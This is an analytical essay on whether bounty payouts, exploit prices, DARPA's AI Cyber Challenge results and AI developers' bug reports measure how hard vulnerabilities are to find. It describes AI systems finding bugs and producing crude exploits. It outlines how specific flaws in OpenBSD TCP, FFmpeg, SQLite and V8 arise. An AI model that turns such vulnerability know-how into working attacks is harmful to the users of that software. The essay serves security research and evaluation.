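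There is also no reliable way to divide a chain's price among its bugs. Suppose a three-bug chain is worth $3 million and the first two bugs are worth little without the third. A buyer who already has those two might pay nearly $3 million for the third, while a buyer who has neither might pay very little for it, even though the bug is equally hard to find in both cases.

Exploits can cost less to develop when there are fewer defences to overcome. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in a Firefox test that cost Anthropic about $4,000, or $2,000 per exploit. Pesoli and colleagues stress that these were crude attacks on a test version without some of the browser's protections. Firefox's other defences would have stopped them. Comparing this $2,000 with the millions a broker might pay for an exploit would therefore be a mistake.

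### The same bug at different prices

Pesoli and colleagues treat the price of a finding as depending on how useful it is to the buyer, how scarce it is, whether the buyer gets it exclusively, the legal risk, and the available substitutes. In their account, the cost of discovering a bug limits supply but does not set the price by itself.

An exploit's price can collapse without any change in how hard the bug is to find. Miller gives the example of a software maker rebuilding its program with a compiler option that blocks a common type of attack. The bug is still there, but the exploit no longer works and its value may drop to zero. A bug's value also depends on whether the affected program comes with the operating system, whether it runs by default, and whether the attacker needs a password, none of which affects how long it takes to spot the mistake in the code.

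Demand for bugs in a popular product can raise both their price and the difficulty of finding more. A bug in a phone's messaging app can be worth millions because so many people carry the phone. High prices attract more searchers, who remove the easy bugs and make the next one harder to find. An obscure industrial program could have bugs that are just as hard to find but have no buyers.

Buyers can also choose a different kind of attack. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, which Pesoli and colleagues cite, found that attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 20% of breaches and by misusing passwords and other credentials in 22%. If a criminal can trick an employee out of a password for a few hundred dollars, a zero-day that achieves the same thing isn't worth much more to them, however long it took to find.

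Difficulty does affect the price in one way. Miller lists how hard a vulnerability is to find among the factors that determine an exploit's value, because a harder bug will probably stay secret for longer. Suppose outsiders have a 10% chance per year of exposing an exploit, and software rewrites remove it at the same rate. The exploit then lasts 1/(0.10 + 0.10), or five years, on average. If the bug were twice as hard to find, the outsiders' rate would fall to 5%, and the average life would rise to 1/0.15, or 6.7 years. A buyer who values each year equally would pay only about a third more for the harder bug.

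### How bounties differ from broker prices

Software makers use bug bounty programmes to buy the information they need to fix bugs. The finder usually doesn't need to build an attack that works reliably on thousands of phones, and the maker pays for secrecy only for as long as it needs to release a fix. The maker sets the price in advance, mainly according to how much harm the bug could cause, so two equally dangerous bugs earn the same even if one took much longer to find.

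As with Schechter's rewards, only the first person to report a bug normally gets paid. This makes it possible to work out how much a searcher who cares only about money should be willing to spend:

break-even search cost = reward × chance of finding a qualifying bug × chance of being first

Suppose the reward is $100,000, a searcher has a 10% chance of finding a bug that qualifies, and that bug has an 80% chance of being new to the programme. To break even on average, the searcher can spend $100,000 × 10% × 80%, or $8,000, which pays for 80 hours of searching at $100 an hour.

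We can also use the formula in reverse to put an upper limit on difficulty. If people keep searching under these conditions and most of them aren't losing money, they spend at most $8,000 per attempt. One attempt in ten succeeds, so finding a bug costs them at most $80,000, or about 800 hours of work. This limit applies to the average difficulty of finding any qualifying bug, and the true figure could be much lower. Using the reward alone would give a limit of $100,000, because that ignores the risk of coming second.

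A researcher's chance of being first to report a bug is uncertain. If a second person also finds one in five of the researcher's bugs, and each is equally likely to report first, the researcher's chance is 90%. It falls quickly when many people search the same code. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models bounty hunters and attackers racing to find the same serious bug. If 20 searchers all work equally hard, each has a 5% chance of finding it first.

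In that model, each hour of searching costs more than the last, and each searcher stops when another hour would cost more than it is expected to earn. An expert's expected reward is then exactly twice the cost of their search. So even if everyone behaves rationally, using the reward as an estimate of the search cost can give a figure twice the true cost.

Real bounty hunters may not be so sensitive to money. Oyama and colleagues cite a study by Sridhar and Ng that covers more than 3,800 programme-months on the HackerOne platform. Larger bounties attracted only slightly more reports, which Sridhar and Ng took to mean that researchers were not motivated mainly by money. Some want a reputation or a job, and some enjoy the work. They may accept bounties worth far less than their time, in which case the bounties would understate the effort their searches took.

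Total payouts are even harder to interpret. Google paid more than $17 million for vulnerability reports in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024, according to Pesoli and colleagues. The total could have risen because people found more bugs, found more serious ones, or received more for each, so the increase is not evidence that bugs in Google's products became easier or harder to find.

### AI-written reports and the programmes that receive them

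AI tools have changed what a bounty measures by making reports, including false ones, easy to produce. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file transfer tool curl, ended its bounty in January 2026 to reduce the number of low-quality reports and the work of checking them, according to SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*. In February he moved curl's reporting back to HackerOne after trying GitHub's system, but did not bring back the bounty.

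GitHub has tightened its rules. CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop* quotes a statement by Jarom Brown, a GitHub security engineer, who wrote that other programmes had the same problem and "some have shut down entirely". GitHub accepts bugs found with AI but wants the sender to confirm them and include a working demonstration.

Oyama and colleagues describe similar changes elsewhere. Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, said its queue of reports had grown by 334% in three weeks, and in March 2026 it announced permanent bans for people who send large numbers of careless reports. The Node.js programme stopped accepting reports from people without a track record. Immunefi limited new researchers to one report a day until they earned a payment, and Cantina began asking for a deposit with each report, which it keeps if the report is spam.

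The bounty for a curl bug fell to zero that January because checking false reports had become too expensive. Real curl bugs had not become easier to find. Suppose a programme pays $5,000 per valid bug and spends $200 checking each report. If one report in five is valid, each valid bug costs the programme $5,000 + 5 × $200, or $6,000. If only one in 50 is valid, the cost is $15,000. The programme may then cut its bounty or close, even though real bugs are as valuable and as hard to find as before.

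The new rules also change how many people search. In one example from Oyama and colleagues' model, a higher cost of taking part reduces the number of expert bounty hunters from about 26 to 9 while the bounty stays the same. Attackers are unaffected because they don't send reports. With fewer people trying to claim it, an unclaimed bounty would be weaker evidence of difficulty. Stenberg made a similar point months before closing curl's bounty, acknowledging that even reducing the reward would put off some highly skilled researchers.

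AI can lower the cost of a search and increase the number of people who find the same bug. If the chance of being first in the earlier example fell from 80% to 40%, the break-even cost would fall from $8,000 to $4,000. The advertised bounty would still be $100,000, so anyone using its size to track difficulty would miss the drop.

Some of these effects may be temporary. Stenberg said the flood of low-quality reports had eased considerably since March 2026 as AI models improved, according to CyberScoop. Pesoli and colleagues expect programmes to pay less for unconfirmed suspicions and more for reports that include a reliable test case, an analysis of the affected versions and a proposed fix. Bounties would then cover more work done after discovery, making them an even worse measure of how hard the bug was to find.

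### Forty bugs and $35,000

AI researchers sometimes report how much money the bugs found by their systems have earned. In *Agentic Fuzzing*, Park and Yun (2026) tested their system, AFuzz, on V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. AFuzz gives an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, a report of an old V8 bug. The model works out what caused the bug, looks for other places where the same mistake could occur, and writes test code to check each one.

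Park and Yun ran AFuzz for about a month on roughly 750 of the 3,146 old reports they had collected. It found 40 bugs, three of which other people had already reported. Google paid $35,000 for four of the bugs: two bounties of $11,000, one of $8,000 and one of $5,000.

The other 36 bugs earned nothing, but they were not necessarily easier to find, because Google's payments depended on impact and timing. Some bugs made V8 round numbers incorrectly or depart from the JavaScript standard in other ways, with no clear security risk. Six were in experimental features that users have to switch on. V8's own fuzzers had found one of the duplicates a day before Park and Yun reported it.

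The paid bugs also show how much a hint can help. One of the $11,000 bugs involved a count that V8 stores in 16 bits, which can hold numbers up to 65,535. Ordinary programs almost never exceed this limit, so they would rarely trigger the bug. But AFuzz started from a report of a very similar mistake elsewhere in V8, which Google's AI system Big Sleep had found in 2025. That report also led AFuzz to the $5,000 bug. Google would presumably have paid the same $16,000 to a person who found both bugs without a hint.

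Park and Yun measured the value of such hints by running AFuzz with and without the old reports. In each case, they spent about $1,000 on AI model use at each of three effort settings. AFuzz found nine bugs with the reports, at about $330 each, and two without them, at about $1,550 each. The bug counts are small and the costs leave out the researchers' time, but these costs come much closer to measuring difficulty than the bounties do, because they include the runs that found nothing.

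The bounties can also be used to check roughly whether the main search paid for itself. AFuzz cost about $19 to $28 per old report in the tests at medium and high effort. If the main search cost about the same per report, its 750 reports cost $14,000 to $21,000 in total, less than the $35,000 in bounties. Without the two largest payments, the bounties would have totaled $13,000 and the search would have lost money. Two of Google's decisions about bug severity could therefore determine whether the search was profitable, without any change in how hard the bugs were to find.

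The cost per bug also depended on how Park and Yun organised the work. With 100 old reports, their full system, which divides the task among four AI agents, found nine bugs for $2,846. A single agent found eight for $1,189, less than half as much per bug. An evaluator who knew only the bounties could not see this difference.

Park and Yun then took 21 of the bugs that AFuzz had found in these tests and ran each version of the system five more times on the old report that had led to each one. At high effort, the four-agent version succeeded in 32 of 105 attempts, or about 30%. This is a discovery rate per model run, given a report known to lead to a bug. It is probably too high for V8 bugs in general, because all 21 came from runs that had already succeeded. Six of them were not found again in any of the five attempts. They may be much harder to find, but a bug with a 30% chance per attempt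 would also be missed five times in a row about 17% of the time.

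## How hard were the bugs in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge?

When Park and Yun reran AFuzz, they could count its failures because they already knew which bugs it should find. Evaluators can plant bugs to count failures on a larger scale. The biggest test of this kind was the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2023 to 2025. The competitors were cyber reasoning systems, which find and repair vulnerabilities without human help.

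In an earlier, similar DARPA contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, automated systems attacked and defended small programs written for the contest. They exploited only 20 of the more than 80 programs in the final. That success rate can't be compared with AIxCC's, because the earlier systems had to work from compiled programs and build real attacks, while AIxCC gave competitors source code and asked only for an input that triggers the bug.

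### The 2025 final

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the final in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Several of them competed in it, and others worked for Kudu Dynamics, the company that organized it. In August 2025, seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models.

The final had 48 scored challenges, based on 24 open-source projects and containing 63 planted bugs. Forty of the bugs were in C code and 23 in Java. Five more challenges had no fuzzing harness and did not count towards the score. The organizers wrote most of the bugs by hand, using old vulnerabilities as inspiration, so that AI models could not recall them. A few of the 63 were real bugs that the organizers came across while preparing the challenges.

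In 16 of the challenges, the systems had to search a whole project of between 19,000 and 4.9 million lines. These full-repository tasks contained 33 of the planted bugs. The other 32 challenges gave the systems a set of code changes to check, as if a developer had just submitted an update, and contained the other 30 bugs. In the code-change tasks that had a planted bug, the update was between 163 and 1,407 lines long. A bug is much easier to find when it must be somewhere in 1,000 new lines than when it could be anywhere in Wireshark.

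A team earned one or two points for an input that triggered a bug and three to six for a patch, with more points for faster work. Because patching bugs earned more points than finding them, the organizers had little reason to make every bug hard to find.

### From 37% to 86%

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted bugs (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Carney's award-ceremony slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, give lower rates of 77% and 61% because the announcement originally put the number of planted bugs at 70, which the organizers later corrected to 63.

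A year earlier, nearly 40 systems had taken part in the semifinal. DARPA (2024) reported that they found 22 planted bugs and patched 15. Carney's slides list 59 planted bugs in total, so the systems found 37% of them and patched 25%.

The two rounds differed in more than the quality of the systems. The semifinal used five projects, including the Linux kernel, and only one of them, the document reader Apache Tika, was among the 24 in the final. The systems ran in a restricted environment in the semifinal, whereas the finalists had large budgets and managed their own cloud machines. The organizers also adopted the standard OSS-Fuzz format for the final because teams had spent so much effort adapting their systems to each semifinal project.

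Zhang and colleagues later tried ordinary fuzzing, without any AI, on the final's 63 bugs and found 34 of them (54%). That is a higher share than all the semifinal systems together found in their round. The semifinal systems could use fuzzers too, so either the final had more bugs that suit fuzzers or the semifinal's setup hindered them. But the finalists also found 22 of the 29 bugs that this fuzzing missed (76%), about twice the semifinal's overall rate. The systems probably did improve a good deal, partly because they could use newer AI models. How much they improved is unknown, and measuring it would require running both generations on the same tasks.

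DARPA also announced an average cost of about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to Carney's slides, a success can be a triggering input, a patch, a verdict on someone else's bug report, or a bundle linking these, so the $152 is the average cost of any such success, not of finding a bug. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted bugs, including patching.

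Even as a cost per success, $152 is hard to reproduce. At that price, $359,000 would buy about 2,360 successes, but the scoring records that Zhang and colleagues published contain only 590 distinct submissions, correct and incorrect. That works out to about $610 per submission. DARPA's figure presumably counts duplicates or leaves out some of the spending.

### What plain fuzzing could find

To learn which bugs a working system should have been able to find, Zhang and colleagues chose parallel fuzzing as a baseline because every finalist used it. They ran it on 16 processor cores that shared useful inputs. Each run lasted up to six hours per harness, or until it found all the bugs planted there. They did this three times and counted a bug as found if any run triggered it. The runs took 8,906 processor hours in total.

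| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by parallel fuzzing | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Missed by parallel fuzzing, found by a finalist | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The baseline had a big advantage over the competitors because Zhang and colleagues fuzzed only the harnesses that led to a planted bug. The projects had 301 harnesses in total, and competitors didn't know which ones those were. The 34 bugs were easy to find for a fuzzer run on the right harnesses, but the finalists faced a harder search.

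But a miss doesn't show that a bug was very hard to find. By the rule of three, a bug missed in three six-hour runs, or 18 hours of fuzzing, probably takes the same 16-core setup at least six hours to find on average. That is a low bar compared with OSS-Fuzz, which keeps fuzzing for years. Luck also affects which bugs are found, because a bug that takes 18 hours on average still has about a 63% chance of turning up in at least one of the three runs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that longer runs, another fuzzer or better seeds could have found more of the bugs.

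Many of the C bugs were deliberately easy. According to the organizers' notes, the bugs in Wireshark, the proxy program shadowsocks and the Linux system manager systemd were there mainly to test whether the systems could write good patches and recognise duplicates. A system had to find a bug before it could show that it could patch it. These three projects contained 21 of the 40 C bugs, and fuzzing could find most of them. The 75% success rate in C therefore reflects the organizers' plans more than the usual difficulty of C bugs.

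Fuzzing found only 17% of the Java bugs. Java programs in the final often required highly structured input such as XML, which random changes tend to break. Several bugs made a program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers are slow to detect. The seeds that came with the Java projects were also worse.

### What the systems found beyond fuzzing

Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 bugs that the fuzzing baseline missed, 22 different bugs in total. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mostly to AI models. Three of the six systems consisted mostly of basic fuzzing plus an AI model, so their results are reasonable evidence for this view, but nobody reran the systems without the models. Five teams had also collected seeds before the competition, which may have helped their fuzzers find some of the bugs.

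Fifteen of the 22 were in code-change tasks, although these tasks contained fewer than half of all the planted bugs. The AI models could read the changes, suspect a particular line and work out an input that would reach it. Two teams had fuzzers built to target chosen parts of the code, but these found no code-change bug that the other systems missed. The systems' success on these tasks shows that they could find a bug in a short update, but it is weaker evidence that they could find the same bug in a whole project.

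The AI models also helped with inputs that have to satisfy complicated rules. Some bugs required a valid spreadsheet or a PDF with a form inside it. Others required compressed data, text that matched a pattern or a value that satisfied a calculation. Someone who reads the code can work out what input is needed, as with the exact image width that held up fuzzers in libpng.

Seven of the bugs were found by neither the baseline nor any finalist. Zhang and colleagues trace some of these failures to a single harness for PDFBox, a Java library that reads PDF files. Inputs to this harness could trigger six bugs that made the program hang or exhaust its memory. Different hangs look nearly identical from outside, so the systems treated them as one bug. The easiest hang also kept interrupting the search before an input could reach the deeper ones. No team tried patching the easiest bug during the search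 so that inputs could get past it.

The other two were in curl. Both lay behind several steps of encoding or encryption, and the AI models made mistakes in those steps. But Stenberg, curl's lead developer, reviewed all six bugs planted in curl in *AIxCC curl details* (2025) and found them fairly straightforward. Three were null pointer mistakes in network protocols that the organizers had invented, and he called one "rather crude" and another "maybe not so sneaky". The two curl bugs that every finalist failed on were among these three.

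Stenberg looked at short excerpts that showed him the mistake, whereas the competing systems had to produce an input that passed every step before the faulty line. A bug can be obvious to a reader and still take hours to trigger. Partly for this reason, three of the finalists could submit patches for bugs that they suspected but couldn't trigger. DARPA's count of 54 includes only bugs that somebody triggered, so a system that spotted the curl mistakes without triggering them would have got no credit for finding them.

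Stenberg thought the harder part might have been telling the planted bugs from everything else the tools reported. The security company ZeroPath had recently sent him more than 600 possible problems in curl's ordinary code. He had also heard that the organizers first meant to put old, real bugs back into the projects, and he didn't know why they hadn't done so for curl. The likely reason is the contamination risk that Zhang and colleagues describe, but avoiding it made the bugs less natural. A few were backdoors marked with the word "flag", a hacking-contest label that real bugs don't carry.

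### Why counting solvers can mislead

The number of teams that found a planted bug is an unreliable measure of its difficulty, because several of the seven systems broke down. If every system had tried every task under similar conditions, a task that six systems solved would presumably be easier than one that a single system solved.

Trail of Bits and Theori, which finished second and third, were competitive early on but scored almost nothing after the third and fourth of the seven phases. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause was Wireshark, whose 47 harnesses needed about a terabyte of disk space in total. Lacrosse's system stopped working when its main scheduling machine ran out of memory. Even Team Atlanta, which won with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up, failed without warning on every challenge based on the Java library POI, which contained seven planted bugs.

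If each working system has a 60% chance of finding a bug, about four systems will find it on average when all seven are running, but only between two and three will when four are running, as in the later phases. Judging difficulty by the number of solvers would therefore make the same bug look harder in a later phase, although the organizers assigned tasks to phases without regard to difficulty.

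Other bugs had few solvers, even though fuzzing could find them, because of how the systems checked their results. One systemd bug causes a crash only the second time an input runs. The organizers ran each input 100 times, but some systems ran it once, got no crash and discarded a correct answer. A bug in the video decoder dav1d required a sanitizer that detects arithmetic errors. Several teams had that sanitizer, but only Trail of Bits handled the bug correctly. Shadowsocks had five separate overflows in one function, and some systems discarded most of them as duplicates.

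Counting only the systems that were running at the time might help, but the teams chose which records to send to the organizers. Zhang and colleagues often could not tell whether a system had failed to find a bug or had never properly searched for it, so they ran their own fuzzing experiment. They concluded that a system that reliably combined plain fuzzing with a simple AI patching tool would have finished in the top three.

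### The hard bugs in FuzzingBrain V2

The team that came fourth later rebuilt its system and tested it on the 40 C bugs. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new system found 36, compared with 29 for Team Atlanta and 14 for the team's original system. The paper classes 12 of the 40 bugs as hard. The new system found nine of those, and Team Atlanta found five.

Sheng and colleagues identified the hard bugs by reviewing all 40 by hand, although they describe the hard ones as bugs that most teams failed to find. They counted a bug as hard if it lay deep in a chain of function calls, if another bug got in its way, or if triggering it took several inputs in sequence. They left out most of the bugs in Wireshark, systemd and the image library libavif, because teams had missed those for reasons to do with building the software. This avoids the worst problem with solver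 counts, but the grading depends on the judgement of people who had built one of the systems under test.

The new system's results also show that some of the excluded bugs were easy. Its background fuzzer found each of Wireshark's six code-change bugs in less than 25 seconds. The two curl bugs that no one had found before took the system 67 and 100 minutes and cost $111 and $130 in AI model use. These times and costs measure difficulty more directly than the labels do, though they come from one system and, for most bugs, apparently from a single run.

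The new system solved both of those curl bugs but missed four others. Zhang and colleagues list three of the four among the bugs that plain fuzzing could find. Three of the four are also in the hard group, so plain fuzzing could find at least two of the hard bugs that the system missed. The system did find one of the four, an overflow in shadowsocks, when Sheng and colleagues removed the stage that checks the AI model's suspicions. So "hard" here means hard for a system of this design, and even then the outcome may depend on which bug the search reaches first.

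When Sheng and colleagues took away the tools that show the AI model which code its input has run, the system still found 28 bugs, but only one of the hard ones. One of the hard curl bugs occurs when the program looks up a time with a leap second, written as 60, in a table with room only for seconds 0 to 59. Curl rejects most such times before they reach the table. The AI model made little progress until the tools showed it that its inputs weren't reaching the faulty function. It then tried different historical leap seconds until one triggered the bug.

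The comparison with the finalists isn't quite fair because Sheng and colleagues gave the new system the right harness and sanitizer for each bug, while the finalists had to cover many combinations during the same few days. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding tool, found 26 bugs with the same information and up to two hours of human guidance per task, only three fewer than Team Atlanta found with neither.

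The AI models probably had not seen the challenges in training, but the dates are too close to be sure. Sheng and colleagues don't discuss this or give the models' training dates. According to Carney's slides, the challenges were due for release in October 2025, and Stenberg could read partial details by the 22nd of that month. Anthropic released the tested models, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, between September and November 2025, and training data usually ends some months before a release.

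The developers had competed in the final, so they had seen the competition's bugs, knew which ones their first system had missed, and could improve the second system accordingly. The bugs they later found in real software are a better check on whether the improvement carries over. Sheng and colleagues report 41 previously unknown bugs in 19 projects, and maintainers had confirmed 26 of these bugs.

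### The bugs nobody planted

The finalists also found real bugs in the challenge projects. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, six in C and 12 in Java. Zhang and colleagues give a total of 25, across ten projects. Woeste gives 27 in *Hack to the Future* and says engineers reproduced all of them. She works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which coordinated the reports to maintainers.

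None of the three accounts explains the difference. The increase most likely came from checking that continued after the award ceremony, since Carney warned in the slides that more information was pending. The count of planted bugs fell by seven, from 70 to 63, while the count of real ones rose by seven, from 18 to 25, but moving seven bugs from one list to the other can't fully explain the changes. If the systems had found those seven, the number of planted bugs found would have dropped below 54, and if they had not, the seven wouldn't be among the 25. The 27 may include issues that Zhang and colleagues merged or rejected.

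Not all of the bugs in the competition were security problems. Apache POI, for example, warns users to expect any type of error when it processes a document, so an input that only causes an error is not a vulnerability by the project's standards.

To judge how hard these bugs were, an evaluator could start with how much fuzzing the code had already received. All the scored challenges used the OSS-Fuzz format, but the organizers added some projects to OSS-Fuzz for the competition, and those may have had almost no fuzzing before then. The format alone is therefore not evidence that a bug had survived years of automated testing. The number of harnesses also varied widely. Curl had 17, while the monitoring tool HertzBeat and a Google library for converting health records had one each. All three are on Woeste's list of affected projects. A new bug in curl would be better evidence of skill than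 one in either of the others, provided that one of curl's existing harnesses could reach it.

Sheng and colleagues describe a later find in a mature library for converting text between formats. The library had an OSS-Fuzz harness, but the harness called a function that always set aside enough memory for the result. The bug was in a second version of the function, which lets the caller decide how much memory to use, so fuzzing with the old harness could never have triggered it. The new system wrote a harness for the second version and confirmed the bug within 12 minutes.

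The age of the code would also help show how hard the bugs were to find. Some challenges had no planted bug and tested only whether the systems would find real ones. In those that asked the systems to check a code change, the change ranged from 3,200 lines to more than a million. People had had little time to find a real bug in a recent update, but one in old code might have survived many searches. Zhang and colleagues do not give the bugs' ages, and they leave out technical details while maintainers prepare fixes. Once the fixes are public, researchers will be able to date the bugs.

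There is already some evidence of rediscovery. Systemd's maintainers found and fixed one bug at about the same time as the competitors did. OSS-Fuzz had found another before anyone reported it, but the project hadn't fixed it yet. Other bugs disappeared between the competition and the reports. Woeste thinks this probably happened because the teams had given their harnesses to the projects, whose own fuzzing then found the same bugs. Those finds were not independent and shouldn't count towards a collision rate, but they suggest that a fuzzer could easily find these bugs once it had the right harness, and that writing the harness was the hard part.

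Much of the material for a closer study is public. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* includes all seven finalists' systems, the scoring software and a tool for browsing the challenges. Researchers could use these to rerun the systems on the planted bugs under equal conditions and record how long each system takes. They could also fuzz the old versions of the projects with the harnesses that existed before the competition, to see which of the real bugs ordinary testing would have found.

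## What do the proxies say about the bugs AI developers report as new?

AIxCC's organizers planted most of the bugs, so researchers could later fuzz for each one and see which systems had missed it. When an AI developer reports new bugs in real software, outsiders usually learn much less. They may learn how old a few of the bugs were, how well tested the program was, and what the successful search cost. The best-documented reports come from Anthropic, Google and the security company AISLE. The maintainers of Firefox and curl have also given their opinions of the bugs reported in their software.

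### What heavy auditing leaves behind

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* how Anthropic searched for new bugs with Mythos Preview. They chose heavily audited programs and argue that people had already fixed almost all the trivial bugs in them, so the remaining bugs are hard to find "almost by definition" and are a good test of a model.

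At best, this survivorship argument shows that the remaining bugs are hard to find for the kinds of searchers who have already looked. Carlini and colleagues themselves report that Opus 4.6, an older model that anyone could use, found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked, including the Linux kernel and encryption libraries. They expect many projects could find hundreds more just by running models already on sale. If so, many of the bugs left in audited code were not hard for an ordinary AI model of early 2026 to find.

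The researchers looked mainly for memory errors, partly because a sanitizer can confirm them. Fuzzers can also detect memory errors, so if they haven't reported one, that is at least some evidence that it is hard to find.

At first, outsiders could examine very few of the bugs. When Anthropic announced its results in April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, and Carlini and colleagues described three that they found particularly interesting. Human experts had checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of them, but severity ratings don't measure how hard a bug is to find.

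### Two mistakes in OpenBSD

The oldest bug was in OpenBSD's code for TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. TCP numbers the data it sends so the receiver can report what has arrived. In 1998 OpenBSD added a feature that lets the receiver report separate ranges of data. The sender keeps a list of the gaps between those ranges.

The code checked the end of each reported range but not the start. This was usually harmless, but another part of the code would crash the computer if a range started both before a certain point and after a later one. Ordinary numbers can't meet both conditions, but TCP's numbers wrap around when they reach their maximum, like a car's odometer, so a start far outside the normal range could.

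Properly working computers never send such a value, so normal use would not have triggered the bug. A reviewer who noticed either mistake could reasonably have dismissed it as harmless. A fuzzer would have needed to open a connection, create a gap in the data and then report an extreme range that closed the gap.

Anthropic's case that the bug was hard to find rests on its age and OpenBSD's reputation for security. OpenBSD's developers are also known for auditing their code, and code exposed to the whole internet is an obvious place to start. But old bugs are common in old code, as Ozment and Schechter found in OpenBSD itself, and nobody has shown who read this file or whether anyone fuzzed it. The bug also only crashes a machine, so exploit brokers would have had little reason to pay for it. The best evidence that it was hard to find, regardless of its age, is that someone had to see that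 two apparently harmless mistakes could combine.

### Was it a $50 bug or a $20,000 bug?

Carlini and colleagues ran their system on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the TCP bug cost under $50. They warn that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could know in advance which run would succeed.

Carlini and colleagues asked the model to rank the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, then told each AI agent to focus on a different file. An agent reading a different part of OpenBSD had little or no chance of finding this bug, so only runs on the right file, or on code closely connected to it, should count as attempts. The researchers don't say how many of those there were, so we can't calculate the discovery rate from the total of a thousand runs.

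If there was only one such run, the model found the bug in its only attempt, but it might not find it every time. Suppose a system has 1,000 files, each containing one bug that a run on that file finds 1% of the time. Running the model once on each file will find about ten bugs. Each of those ten will have been found in its only attempt, even though the model would miss it 99 times out of 100.

Repeating the search on the same file would show how often it finds the bug. Park and Yun did this when they reran AFuzz on reports that had led to bugs. A hundred more runs at $50 each would cost $5,000. If 30 of them found the bug, someone who already knew which file to search would spend about $167 on average to find it ($50 divided by 0.3).

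Someone who didn't know which file contained the bug would have to search all thousand. Each pass through them costs $20,000, and finding this particular bug would take 3.3 passes on average. If the files were in random order, the successful pass would end about halfway through, so the expected cost is about $57,000. Ranking the files would reduce that cost.

Finding any bug at all is much cheaper. The thousand runs produced several dozen other findings, so if there were 40 in total, each cost up to $500. These costs differ by a factor of more than 300, although both come from the same search by the same model. The whole search was arguably cheap compared with expert labour, but none of the published figures gives the chance of finding this bug again.

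### Five million visits to one line of FFmpeg

Anthropic's second example was in FFmpeg's code for H.264, a common video format that divides each frame into slices and each slice into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to. The table can hold numbers only up to 65,535, and FFmpeg uses 65,535 to mean that a block belongs to no slice. The counter that numbers the slices can go higher, so in a frame with enough slices, one of them is numbered 65,535. FFmpeg then treats a block that doesn't exist as real and writes outside its memory.

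A real video has only a handful of slices per frame, so people could watch videos for years without triggering this.

A developer made the mistake behind the bug in 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when someone reorganised the code. Anthropic counts from 2010 to get its figure of 16 years. A program that dated the bug by its oldest faulty line could report 23 years, even though there was no vulnerability to find in the first seven.

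Sixteen years is a long time for an FFmpeg vulnerability to last, since Alexopoulos and colleagues found an average lifetime of 3.0 years, but some last that long by chance. If every FFmpeg bug were equally hard to find and lifetimes followed an exponential curve with that average, about 0.5% would survive 16 years. Anyone who picks the oldest bug from a large collection will probably pick one that lasted this long.

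Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme giving selected organizations access to Mythos Preview, adds that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. By the rule of three, each run of the line probably had at most a 3 in 5 million chance of triggering the bug. That limit applies only to the kinds of inputs those tools generated. A fuzzer that makes only videos with a few slices per frame could run the line five billion times with no chance of triggering the bug.

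Five million hits is also a small number for a fuzzer. At 10,000 inputs a second, a fuzzer would reach it in a little over eight minutes if every input ran the line once. Anthropic doesn't name the tools or explain what counts as a hit. If each run of the line counted separately, five million hits could represent even less testing. A high-definition frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has 8,160 blocks, so if the line ran once per block, five million hits would amount to about 613 frames, or 20 seconds of video. The rule of three also requires independent trials, and visits to the line within one video are far from independent.

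Coverage feedback would not have helped much either, because each extra slice runs mostly the same code as the one before and so gives a fuzzer little sign of progress. A person or an AI model reading the code only needs to notice that the counter can exceed the largest number in the table. One of AFuzz's $11,000 bugs in V8 involved the same kind of mistake.

The evidence supports the claim that the FFmpeg bug was very hard to find for fuzzers whose videos had a normal number of slices. Carlini and colleagues make the broader claim that every fuzzer and every human reviewer had missed it, which nobody can know. They also think the bug would be difficult to turn into a working attack, so someone who found it earlier might have had little reason to sell or report it.

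The whole FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. It also found several other vulnerabilities, which suggests that serious bugs were still fairly common in FFmpeg. In August 2026, AISLE announced six more high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in FFmpeg, one of them 19 years old.

### Google's attempt to fuzz its own find

Google's researchers tried to find their AI system's bug again by fuzzing, a step missing from Anthropic's account of FFmpeg. Google Project Zero (2024) reported that the system, Big Sleep, had found a memory error in SQLite, a database engine. The team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software.

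The researchers gave Big Sleep recent changes to SQLite as a starting point and asked it to look for related problems that might remain. In the successful run, it found a bug only loosely related to the change. SQLite identifies the columns of a table by number but uses −1 for a special column. One function didn't handle the −1 and could write outside the memory set aside for it.

The bug's age would be no evidence of how hard it was to find, because SQLite's developers fixed it before it reached an official release. SQLite's long history of fuzzing is also weak evidence, because that fuzzing had hardly tested this code. OSS-Fuzz tested a version without the optional feature that contained the bug. Another harness used an older copy of the function, which didn't have the mistake. A third setup could have reached the bug, but few people seemed to use it.

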